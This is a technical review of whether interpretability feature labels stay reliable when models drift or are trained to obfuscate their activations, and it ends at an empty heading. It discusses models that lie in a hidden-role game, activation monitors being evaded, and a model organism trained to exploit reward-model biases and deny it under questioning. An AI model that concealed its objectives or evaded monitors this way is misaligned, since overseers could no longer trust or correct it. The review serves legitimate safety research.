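# Robustness of feature labels to models trained to obfuscate their activations

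## What a feature label claims and how it can become false

A feature label is a short description, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "concealment", of what a pattern of activity inside a language model responds to. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, use these labels to describe what a model is processing at a given moment. The labels matter for safety because a model's honest answer and a competent lie can look the same. If a pattern labeled "strategic manipulation" becomes active during a task, developers may take it as evidence of what the model intends. How good that evidence is depends on what the label originally meant and whether it is still accurate after further training.

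### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes an activation, which is a long list of numbers, for each token. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, therefore start from two hypotheses. The first is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The second is that a model stores more concepts than the list has entries by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

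To find the directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network, on the activations of a finished model. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into one number for each entry $i$ of a large dictionary:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is a list of weights as long as $x$, the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, $b_i$ is a constant, and ReLU replaces a negative result with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from these numbers:

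$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each dictionary entry is a feature. The number $f_i(x)$ is its strength on this token, $d_i$ is its direction, and $c$ is a constant. Training looks for the weights that make a two-part loss small, on average over many activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The reconstruction part is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The sparsity part grows with the total activity of the features, so minimizing the loss favors describing each token with only a few of them. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. The sum includes the length of $d_i$ because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking $f_i$ and stretching $d_i$.

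Templeton and colleagues trained three such dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, roughly 65% of which were never active over ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Any information in the remaining variance has no feature and therefore no label.

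The loss has no term for meaning, and training yields numbered directions without names. These directions depend partly on chance, and a label applies only to one dictionary for one model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that labels differ between features that reappear when training starts from a different random seed and features that do not. The word "substring" occurs in 11.3% of the explanations of the stable features and in 38.9% of those of the unstable ones.

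### Writing and scoring a label

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline for labeling features that are too numerous to label by hand. They ran ten million tokens through the model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they showed a second language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and asked it for a short interpretation. They estimated the cost at $200 for a million features.

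The choice of excerpts affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the most strongly activating excerpts are often concise and specific but miss much of what the feature responds to. Labels based on excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths can be too broad to mean anything. Current practice combines both kinds of sampling. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the labelling model receives up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the range, and writes a one-sentence label.

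Scoring works by prediction. Another model reads the label and some fresh text, and has to say where the feature is active. In simulation scoring it predicts a strength $\hat{a}_t$ for every token $t$, and the score is the correlation with the true strengths $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

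The bars denote averages. A perfect prediction gives 1 and an unrelated one gives about 0. Detection scoring takes less compute because the scoring model answers yes or no for a whole excerpt. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the version in SAEBench, a common benchmark, as the share of excerpts the model answers correctly. In fuzzing, the scoring model sees an excerpt with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the label.

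A high fuzzing score is weaker evidence for a label than it seems, because a rule that never reads the label can also score highly. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined the fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia, a public library of features, stores for 500 random features of the small model GPT-2. The active excerpts are 17 tokens long, and the strongest activation is nearly always in the centre. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on active and inactive excerpts) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code. Under a different assumption about their placement, the centre-token rule scores only 0.880, but a rule that just counts the marks still scores 0.969.

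The labels still carry some information. On ordinary text without the positional cue, one scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Chen recommends printing the score of the best label-blind rule next to every label score.

### Topic, use and motive

Templeton and colleagues describe a feature for biding time and hiding strength. If it becomes active while a model answers a question, a reader might conclude that the text relates to biding one's time. A stronger conclusion is that the model is using the idea to produce its answer, and a still stronger one is that the model is itself biding its time. Label scores provide evidence only about the first conclusion.

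Researchers have to intervene on a model to show that it uses a concept. Templeton and colleagues did this by steering, which means fixing a feature at an artificially high or low value and observing the output. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. When they set a feature for secrecy to five times its maximum, the model planned in its reasoning scratchpad to lie to the user and keep a secret. These features can therefore drive behaviour that matches their labels, but the values used are far above any that occur in normal text. After a similar test with a feature for hatred and slurs, Templeton and colleagues note that the result does not mean the model would say such things when operating normally.

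A strongly active feature may also matter little to the answer. On a question about the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal changed the answer most. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, a step in the reasoning, ranked 70th by activity. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that the labels of the most active features can be a poor guide to what the model is computing.

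A model can also give a wrong answer when the correct one is decodable from its activations. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) describes a task in which a model reads a list of pairings, then some distracting text, and has to recall one pairing. When the open model gpt-oss-20B answered wrongly, a separate classifier could still read the correct pairing from its activations 73% of the time. Someone using that classifier would have reported that the model "knew" the answer it failed to give. Ravulapalli and Chadha also warn against the opposite inference, that the model must have discarded the information, because a model could always give the same answer while the score of the losing answer varied exactly with the truth.

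A feature's label is an even less reliable guide to the model's motive. The texts that most activate the biding-time feature come from human stories: a man who "held his peace for nearly ten years", soldiers who wait for a better moment, someone who plans revenge. The model learned the idea from such material, so the feature can be active because the model is reading a novel or summarising a history of coups. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. They add that a model may use a feature for dangerous AI to explain that its developers trained it to be harmless. Steering doesn't reveal motive either, because a model pushed towards secrecy will behave secretively whatever its motive. A label can be evidence of motive only if someone has checked it in cases where the motive, or at least the behaviour, was known by other means.

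### Features and probes

Much of the evidence on how well detectors keep working as a model changes comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled activations to detect one concept. Wehner and Fritz (2025) train a typical probe in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They generated 500 responses with Gemma-3-1B, averaged the activations over each response, used a separate text classifier to label each response "toxic" or "not toxic", and fitted a logistic regression to predict those labels from the averaged activations. The regression gives a direction $w$ and a constant $b$, and the probe flags a response as toxic when $w \cdot x + b$ exceeds a threshold, where $x$ is the response's averaged activation.

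A linear probe and an SAE encoder both compare an activation with a fixed direction, and both miss a concept if the activation moves away from that direction. To that extent, evidence that a model can evade probes suggests that it may also evade SAE features.

A probe is trained on examples already labeled with a concept, whereas a feature's direction is found first and named afterward, so a feature can have a wrong name in a way that a probe with good training labels cannot. A probe can also be trained for any concept that someone has examples of, but the dictionary may have no feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. For a few concepts, they computed simple probe directions from the same handful of examples that had led them to a feature. They could not interpret these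 directions from the texts that activated them, and in most cases steering with them failed where steering with the feature had worked. Two detectors for the same concept may therefore use quite different directions, and one can fail while the other still works.

Repairing a probe means training a new one on the changed model, which requires only fresh activations and the old training labels, but a new SAE has new features, and each of them needs a new name.

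### How a label comes to be false

Some labels are wrong from the start. The labelling model infers a label from a few dozen excerpts, and such models are prone to unfaithful explanations, as *DECODE* (2026) notes in its study of labelling failures. A label based on input text can also miss what a feature does. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words associated with reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it.

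Other labels are correct on the texts used to test them but fail on others. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how reliably features respond to new texts similar to those that activate them. They gave a language model 15 activating examples per feature, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those responded to at most a fifth. Poorly matched texts don't explain these failures, because human judges in a blind comparison rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, against 83% of texts that did activate it.

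About 6% of well-scored labels is a small share, but the test excluded rare features and features that failed on shortened versions of their own examples. Tian and colleagues say this filtering may favour simpler features. Average sensitivity also falls as dictionaries grow.

One known cause is absorption. A feature for mathematics may stay inactive on a text about algebra because a more specific algebra feature is active instead, and the sparsity penalty favors one active feature over two. These exceptions do not appear in the examples used to write the label, and *DECODE* notes that evaluating features one at a time does not detect them. A feature labeled "deception" could therefore respond to most lies in fiction but stay inactive on one particular kind of lie that a model tells in its work. Even without absorption, a label based on text the model reads may not apply to what the model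 does. Templeton and colleagues, for example, trained their dictionaries on text that contained no conversations in the format in which people use the model. Their features did carry over to images, which the training data also lacked, so a label can still hold when the type of input changes.

The remaining way to fail needs no mistake by anyone. A label can be right, on all relevant inputs, until the model changes.

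### Drift in two dimensions

Take a model whose activations have only two numbers, and a frozen detector that reads the direction (1, 0) with a threshold of 1. The model writes the concept, say concealment, as the activation (3, 0). The reading is

$$1 \times 3 + 0 \times 0 = 3,$$

which is above the threshold, and the label "concealment" is active. In the terms of the encoder formula, the threshold is a constant $b$ of −1, and the feature has strength 3 − 1 = 2.

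After further training the model writes the same concept as (0.5, 2.9). The detector has not changed, and its reading is now

$$1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 2.9 = 0.5.$$

That is below the threshold, so ReLU returns zero and the label does not fire. Yet the activation's length has barely changed, from 3 to about 2.94, while its direction has turned by about 80 degrees. A direction refitted to the new activations is roughly (0.17, 0.99) and gives a reading of about 2.9.

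The model's behaviour can stay the same. Later layers, like the detector, multiply the activation by weights. Training adjusts all layers together, and if it has rotated the later layers' weights along with the concept, they receive almost the same signal as before. The detector is outside the model, and nobody has adjusted it. The detector can also make the opposite error. If training now places a harmless concept at (2, 0), the detector reads 2 and falsely reports concealment.

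Ordinary updates to real models produce the same pattern, even without training against a monitor. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, private data, high-stakes situations and requests that call for refusal. Duan then froze the probes and tested them again after twelve kinds of update. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, did little harm. After fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new examples, between 43% and 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC, and almost 14% fell below 0.70. Private-data probes degraded most and refusal probes least. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the loss, so most of the information was still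 present but encoded differently.

The closest evidence for SAE features comes from *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026). Chopra fine-tuned the small model Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared its activations before and after by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way. The similarity of the raw activations never fell below 0.96, so on that measure alone the old labels would have seemed safe to use. But the similarity of the feature strengths that a frozen SAE computed from those activations fell as low as 0.557, in a late layer after training on logical inference. This figure does not measure the share of labels that became false, and the change may have been concentrated in a few features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that the shifts in a larger model fine-tuned on mathematics were mainly in a small subset of features.

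Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, can also rotate feature directions. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), newly trained probes separated reasoning from recall almost perfectly both before and after such training, though the separating direction had changed substantially. Drift can involve more than rotation. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 steps of continued training, and that undoing a rotation corrected only about half of the drift. A more general linear map with a constant shift restored the probes in all nine cases. Dingeto also tried a training objective that pulled activations towards their own reconstructions. Even retrained probes then lost accuracy, because the activations had lost the information the probes detected.

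Drift is common but not universal. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether probes for a text's authorship carry over from a base model to the version after post-training, the stage that turns it into an assistant. The probes carried over at the positions of the text itself, with little loss in nearly every model and layer, but the post-trained model used the information differently at later positions. A label can therefore remain accurate about the text while the concept's role in the answer changes.

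None of these updates targeted the monitor itself. Wehner and Fritz review studies that did. Bailey and colleagues in December 2024, and then training studies in 2025, found that they could make activation monitors miss a behaviour that continued, though only within limits. Some of these monitors were built on SAE features. Such a change in activations is called obfuscation. The term does not imply that the model intends anything, and whether a model could ever hide its activations deliberately is a separate dispute. In the two-dimensional example, the detector reads 0.5 regardless of what turned the activation, and it could also read 0.5 if the model had stopped concealing. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a record of the behaviour itself, and often a refitted probe as well.

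## Deception labels that stayed silent while models lied

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) examined how feature labels behave when ordinary models lie. It used a game with assigned roles, so researchers knew the truth in advance and could check the models' statements against it. Nobody had trained these models to hide anything from a monitor, yet most of the features with deception labels stayed inactive when the models lied.

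### The game and the definition of a lie

The game adapts Secret Hitler, a party game in which one team wins by getting its hidden leader elected. The model reads a prewritten transcript of five rounds, learns that it is the Fascist Leader, and must give a speech as a candidate in round six. Two other players ask it directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them and the incoming president can pardon offenders. The model will probably lose the game if it answers honestly, but may win if it lies.

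DeLeeuw and colleagues counted an answer as a lie if the model named the wrong team. This yes-or-no definition is easy to apply, but it excludes evasive answers, which may be the more common form of deception. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 games of Among Us, another hidden-role game, and found that models deceived mainly by equivocating.

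All 38 models lied at least once, including versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. Grok 3 had the lowest rate, with two lies in ten trials. Lying at least once is a weak test, because a model that lies 20% of the time has an 89% chance of doing so in ten trials ($1 - 0.8^{10}$). The political setting was not essential, since all six models that played a version with snails and slugs also lied.

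The prompt begins by telling the model to play ruthlessly to win, so DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that their results can't show that deception arises spontaneously. One could also object that a model bluffing at the user's request deceives only simulated players. Some models planned the lie in their written reasoning. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that it could claim to be a Liberal because the system couldn't verify this. But the feature analysis covered only Gemma and Llama models, so there are no feature readings for the clearest cases of planning.

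### Which labels responded

For the smaller model, DeLeeuw and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They searched a dictionary of about 16,000 features for automatically written labels containing words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "manipulation". Four of the features they found were dormant in most of the lies:

- 14971, "deception and betrayal"
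- 1741, "falsehoods in political speech"
- 6442, "deception and manipulation"
- 10248, "misinformation in news contexts"

Only feature 5665, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. The four dormant features also did not activate on selected transcripts from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its use of inside information from its managers.

The evidence that the deception features stayed inactive is thin. DeLeeuw and colleagues give no activation rates, and an appendix describes features 14971 and 1741 as "consistently flagged". That phrase may refer to the keyword search, but if it refers to activation, it contradicts the main text. They also don't compare the lies with honest answers to the same prompt, which makes the secrecy feature hard to interpret. The prompt has "Secret" in its title and describes secret loyalties, so a feature for secrecy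 as a topic could be active whether the model lies or confesses.

Topic may also explain why the other four features did not activate. A label reflects the texts that activate the feature, and texts about deception tend to mention betrayal, fraud or fake news. The sentence "I am a Liberal" mentions none of these and is a lie only because of a role given to the model much earlier in the prompt. A topic feature should respond to the word "deception" in the prompt, but DeLeeuw and colleagues do not specify at which tokens they read the features.

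### Steering the deception features

The larger model was Llama 3.3 70B, which DeLeeuw and colleagues steered through a dashboard from Goodfire, an interpretability company. The scale ran from −1, which suppresses a feature completely, to +1, which maximizes it. The researchers hand-picked more than 100 features with labels about deception, lying, scheming, identity and similar ideas, and tested them in the snail version of the game. The model was the leader of the slugs, but it kept claiming "I am a Snail" with the deception features at their minimum. It lied with "tactical deception and misdirection methods" at either end of the scale. The dashboard did work for ordinary topics. For example, the model stopped mentioning bananas when a banana feature was suppressed.

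There were three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but made the text mostly incoherent. Maximizing a feature for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies. Maximizing "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly, so at least one feature with a deception label can influence lying.

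The failed suppressions are weaker evidence than they seem, because suppressing a feature that is already at zero during a lie changes nothing. The detailed activation results concern Gemma and the steering results concern Llama, so the study doesn't show, for any single feature, both that it was silent and how steering it affected the model. DeLeeuw and colleagues also suggest that the features behind strategic deception may be tied to the ability to play the game. If so, some of the interventions that produced gibberish may have targeted a feature that was involved in deception.

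Steering had a much clearer effect in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce the output of one of the model's internal computations from that computation's input. Suppressing two features labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information" made all the deceptive answers non-deceptive. Suppressing other pairs of deception features did so for 45.8% of the answers on average.

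The "deception" that Lim and colleagues studied, however, was keeping a secret on instruction. Their prompt told the model to keep a random string hidden, and they counted an answer as deceptive if it did not reveal the string. They also listed a feature only if steering it had flipped an answer, which guaranteed some success. Steering toward deception was less reliable. Amplifying the ten most frequent features made 21% of the non-deceptive answers deceptive, but it also made half of the deceptive answers non-deceptive.

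In both studies, the labels that best matched behaviour were about secrecy, and so were the prompts. The silence is also not universal, since features labelled as concealment and manipulation did activate in Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model from Anthropic.

### Do unlabelled activations carry the signal?

DeLeeuw and colleagues contrast the silent labels with an experiment that ignored labels and looked at SAE activations as a whole. They wrote 149 prompts that gave a 70B Llama model an opportunity for insider trading. They sorted the responses into "engagement" if the model made the trade, "helpful" if it found the trade but did not execute it, and "refusal" for everything else. Most were refusals. For each feature $i$ they then computed the difference between its average strength in the engagement and refusal groups:

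$$D_i = \left|\,\bar{f}_i^{\text{ engagement}} - \bar{f}_i^{\text{ refusal}}\right|$$

Heatmaps of the features that differed most between the groups showed a clear contrast, as did two-dimensional maps made with t-SNE, which places items with similar activations close together. The pattern appeared with SAEs for both an 8B Llama model and the 70B model.

"Engagement" means making a trade, and a model can make an illegal trade openly, so this result is not evidence that the activations contain information about lying that the labels miss. The top features from the 8B model are labeled "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". One would expect these subjects in trade orders and in refusals to place them, so the labels seem to have worked well as descriptions of topic.

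The choice of features is also a problem. Each SAE has about 65,000 features, and with so few responses, many will differ between the groups by chance. Even if none were related to the behaviour, a test with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would flag about 65. DeLeeuw and colleagues used the same responses to rank the features and to make the heatmaps, so the heatmaps would have shown some contrast even without a real difference. The t-SNE maps have no error rate, and their clusters could reflect shared wording, because the prompts recombine a limited set of phrases. A classifier tested on responses not used to choose the features would be better evidence.

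DeLeeuw and colleagues take the agreement between the two SAEs as a sign that models of different sizes represent ethical decisions similarly. But they describe only one set of classified responses, from the 70B model, so the 8B model was apparently processing choices it had not made. Both SAEs could simply be responding to differences in the text.

*Rift* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison by pairing lies with truthful answers about the same facts, so a difference in topic can't explain its result. Residual rank, an unlabelled measure of the activations, was higher for the lie in every pair, even when the model had invented the lie itself. However, the truthful answers came from a cooperative setting, so the measure may be detecting the instructions or the situation rather than the lie. The result is still better evidence than the insider-trading maps that lying can leave a trace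 in the activations that no feature label describes.

### How far labels move when the wording changes

A label can also depend on how a sentence happens to be worded. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this dependence. On their definition, an SAE is robust if texts with similar meanings activate similar features and texts with different meanings activate different ones. Nobody can measure meaning directly, so they use the number of edited tokens as a substitute. For a text $x$ with feature strengths $z$, they look for the edited text $x'$, with strengths $z'$, that changes the features most:

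$$\max_{x'} \; d_z(z, z') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_x(x, x') \le \varepsilon$$

Here $d_x$ counts the tokens inserted, deleted or replaced, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest number allowed. The distance between features depends on the overlap between the $k$ most active ones, written $I_k$:

$$d_z(z, z') = 1 - \frac{|I_k(z) \cap I_k(z')|}{k}$$

If 14 of the 20 most active features stay the same, the overlap is 0.7 and the distance is 0.3. A robust SAE keeps the maximum distance small. It also keeps the features of very different texts far apart, which Li and colleagues test separately.

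Li and colleagues tested SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B on four sets of short texts, changing one token in each text. When they chose the token to do the most damage, only about 20% to 30% of the most active features remained. A different choice of token nearly doubled the feature overlap with an unrelated text. Attempts to switch off individual features succeeded about 90% of the time.

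These edits had little effect on probes on the raw activations. The share of texts in which a probe missed its concept rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, which suggests that the SAE is more fragile than the model. But the comparison is somewhat uneven, because the probes detected broad concepts such as harmful requests, while the overlap falls when any top feature changes, even one unrelated to harm. The number of edited tokens is also only a rough measure of how much the meaning changed, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence.

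Ordinary synonyms are the more relevant test for a model that nobody is trying to fool. Li and colleagues had another language model write 50 versions of each text with one word replaced by a synonym. The average overlap fell to between 66% and 73%, but none of the individual features they tracked switched on or off. They tracked the most and least active features on each text, which should be the hardest to flip, so a weakly active deception feature could be less stable. Rewording can therefore change the list of top labels an auditor sees, but this test gives no reason to think it switches off a strongly active feature.

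### Faithful at one input but not around it

An SAE's copy of an activation may be accurate for one sentence and poor for a close paraphrase. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a way to bound the error over a whole neighbourhood. For one sentence and one layer, they record the activations that a set of paraphrases produces at a chosen word. They then draw a box $\mathcal{H}$ that runs from the lowest to the highest recorded value of each entry. The SAE is $\delta$-equivalent to the model in this box if

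$$\lVert h - \mathrm{SAE}(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}$$

The left side is the largest error in any single entry. Suppose an SAE reconstructs the activation (3, 0) as (2.9, 0.1), an error of 0.1. If it reconstructs another point in the box, (2.8, 0.4), as (3, −0.2), the error there is 0.6, so $\delta$ must be at least 0.6 even though the first error was smaller.

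Searching the box for points with large errors gives a lower bound on the smallest valid $\delta$. Verification software gives an upper bound, an error that no point in the box can exceed. For the first layer of GPT-2, the typical upper bound was below 1, similar to the differences that Ladner and Althoff saw in the model's own activations under such changes. Both bounds rose in later layers. The rise in the lower bound matters more, because a high upper bound alone could result from the software overestimating the error.

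The active features changed too. Ladner and Althoff compared sets of the top 20 features using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets that share 14 features have an index of 14/26, or 0.54. Across SAEs and transcoders for five model families, the worst points they found in boxes built from single-synonym paraphrases had average indices between 0.37 and 0.79. In boxes built from complete rephrasings, the averages ranged from 0.13 to 0.54.

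The worst points in these figures come from a search inside the box and may not correspond to any real text, so the figures do not show what happens when a user rewords a sentence. In the paper's main example, a request about how someone could "culture" a sample, four of the eight most active features on "culture" had biological labels. All four disappeared at a point in the box built from paraphrases such as "somebody" for "someone", but Ladner and Althoff do not show that the reworded request has this effect. Some changes in features may also be correct, because a faithful SAE should reflect real changes in the model, and GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases.

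Retraining can reduce the error. Ladner and Althoff fine-tuned an SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2 with a loss that penalizes errors throughout the box, and the upper bound fell by about 90%. The labels benefited much less. Only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to stay in the top 20 everywhere in the box. With $s$ certain survivors out of $K$ features, the guaranteed Jaccard index is

$$\underline{J} = \frac{s}{2K - s}$$

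which gives 0.05 to 0.08 here. More features may survive in practice, but the method cannot guarantee it.

The retraining also made reconstruction of the original sentences slightly worse. In a box extending only 0.01 in each direction, the median upper bound rose from about 11 to 30. The average number of active features per input fell from 74 to 14, which makes the output easier to read but means many features now respond to different inputs. Ladner and Althoff do not test whether the old labels still fit.

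### What a silent label can mean

A feature labeled "deception" may stay inactive while a model lies because it responds to the topic of deception, not the act. Researchers can check this by comparing the feature's activations on honest texts about fraud and on lies about neutral subjects. The dictionary may also have no single feature for lying. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a feature that must activate whenever a model deceives is only the easiest possible case for a detector.

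Another possible explanation is that the model does not process its answer as a lie. It may treat the statement as a move in a game, or it may have lost track of its role, as smaller models in *The Secret Agenda* often did. Under the yes-or-no definition, a confused model that names the wrong team counts as lying. Asking the model privately which team it is on would help distinguish confusion from bluffing.

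How much silence should reassure a developer depends on how often the label is silent in each case:

$$\frac{P(\text{lie} \mid \text{silent})}{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{silent})} = \frac{P(\text{lie})}{P(\text{honest})} \times \frac{P(\text{silent} \mid \text{lie})}{P(\text{silent} \mid \text{honest})}$$

In a hypothetical example, 10% of answers are lies, and a deception-labeled feature is inactive on 90% of lies and 95% of honest answers. Inactivity then lowers the probability of a lie only from 10% to about 9.5%. DeLeeuw and colleagues report neither rate for the dormant features, so readers cannot do this calculation for those features.

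Detecting obfuscation requires taking the same measurements before and after training. If a label responded to 80% of known lies before training but only 10% afterwards, and the model kept lying, its activations have probably changed in a way that hides the lying. If the label responded to only 10% of lies from the start, its failure to respond after training is not evidence of obfuscation.

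## Concealment features in a model trained to hide its objective

To measure the same features before and after training, researchers need a model with a known secret, and saved copies from each stage of its training. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a known fault so that they can test detection methods on it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by training a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to deny this when asked.

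### The blind audit

The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25* reports that the model first learned about 52 invented biases of reward models from synthetic documents. One such bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training on example chats taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases. It then exploited the other five too, which suggests that it had learned something more general than the individual behaviors it was trained on.

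Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. Two used SAEs to quickly find features related to reward-model bias, which led them to the objective. A third team had the training data but no SAEs. It succeeded by writing the opening of the model's answer to look like a private scratchpad and letting the model continue. The fourth team could only query the model and failed. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, some features linked to the objective were active even on innocuous questions.

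The features that helped the teams represented the content of the hidden objective, not its concealment. The SAE's training data included the synthetic documents about the biases, an advantage that an auditor may lack in practice. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a later attempt to automate the same audit. An AI agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of runs, and in 42% when an outer program combined the findings of many agents. Interpretability tools and data search were key to success. The developers had used this audit to improve the agents, so the rates may be too optimistic.

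### The open replication

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the organism from Llama 3.3 70B in three stages. In document training, they trained the model to predict the synthetic texts about the biases. In exploitation training, they used direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the answer that exploited more biases relative to the other.

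In the last stage, interrogation training, Claude questioned the model over several turns to try to make it confess. Sheshadri and colleagues sampled some of the model's answers normally and others with an instruction to lie and never mention reward models. They then used DPO to train the model to favor answers that concealed the objective over those that revealed it.

After interrogation training, confessions fell to almost zero, but the model kept exploiting the biases at about the same rate. In one conversation, the questioner asked why the model had given a probability both as a percentage and as odds. Before the training, the model attributed the habit to a bias in the reward models used to train it. Afterwards, it called the format a helpful way of expressing probabilities.

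Sheshadri and colleagues also analyzed the model with a public SAE from Goodfire, trained on the original Llama without the synthetic documents. They added up each feature's activity at the start of the model's answers and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. Feature 30277 stood out because it was active where the model exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. A label based on those texts would have given an auditor no reason to connect the feature with film recommendations.

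In this case, the label no longer covers what the feature responds to after training. But Sheshadri and colleagues knew the secret when they picked the feature out of the 20, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know the secret.

### Comparing concealing and confessing answers

James Hoffend, an independent researcher, used the released model and data to look for features of concealment itself, and published two analyses on an online forum. The first used 3,573 pairs of stored answers. Each pair had the same prompt, but one answer concealed the objective and the other confessed it. Hoffend ran the text of each answer through the final model, averaged the layer 50 activations over the answer's tokens, and passed the average through the Goodfire SAE, which has 65,536 features. He scored each feature by the difference between its average strength on the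 concealing answers and on the confessing ones. DeLeeuw and colleagues used the same difference in their insider-trading analysis, but Hoffend kept its sign, so a positive score means the feature was more active on the concealing answers.

To guard against chance differences, Hoffend used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{65{,}536} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-7}$$

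Hoffend reports that 43 features passed the significance threshold and were more active on concealing text. The published table has at least one error, since it lists feature 4028 as significant with a p-value of $4.47 \times 10^{-6}$, about six times the threshold. The code also counts significant differences in either direction, so the count alone does not show that all 43 were more active on concealing text.

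The differences are small compared with the variation between answers. In an unpaired test with $n$ answers in each group (3,573 here), the difference in standard deviations is

$$d = t\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where $t$ is the test statistic. The lowest p-value in the table belongs to feature 6725 and corresponds to a $t$ of about 11.4, so $d$ is about 0.27. If the strengths were normally distributed, that would give an AUROC of about 0.58. For feature 33404 the same calculation gives about 0.54. Real feature strengths are not normal, so these are rough figures, but they suggest that neither feature would be of much use as a detector alone. Several features together could do better. Hoffend did not test a combined classifier on new answers.

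Hoffend named some features after reading the texts that activated them most. Feature 6725 became "Generic AI Self-Description" because it responded to phrases such as "As an AI language model". Feature 53054 became "Appreciative Deflection" because the texts often opened with praise for the question and then moved away from it. The word "deflection" implies a purpose, but praise can also precede a confession, as when the model began its confession in the conversation about odds with "You've raised some excellent points". Hoffend presents the names as descriptions of correlations and did not use steering to test what the features do.

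### What the controls rule out

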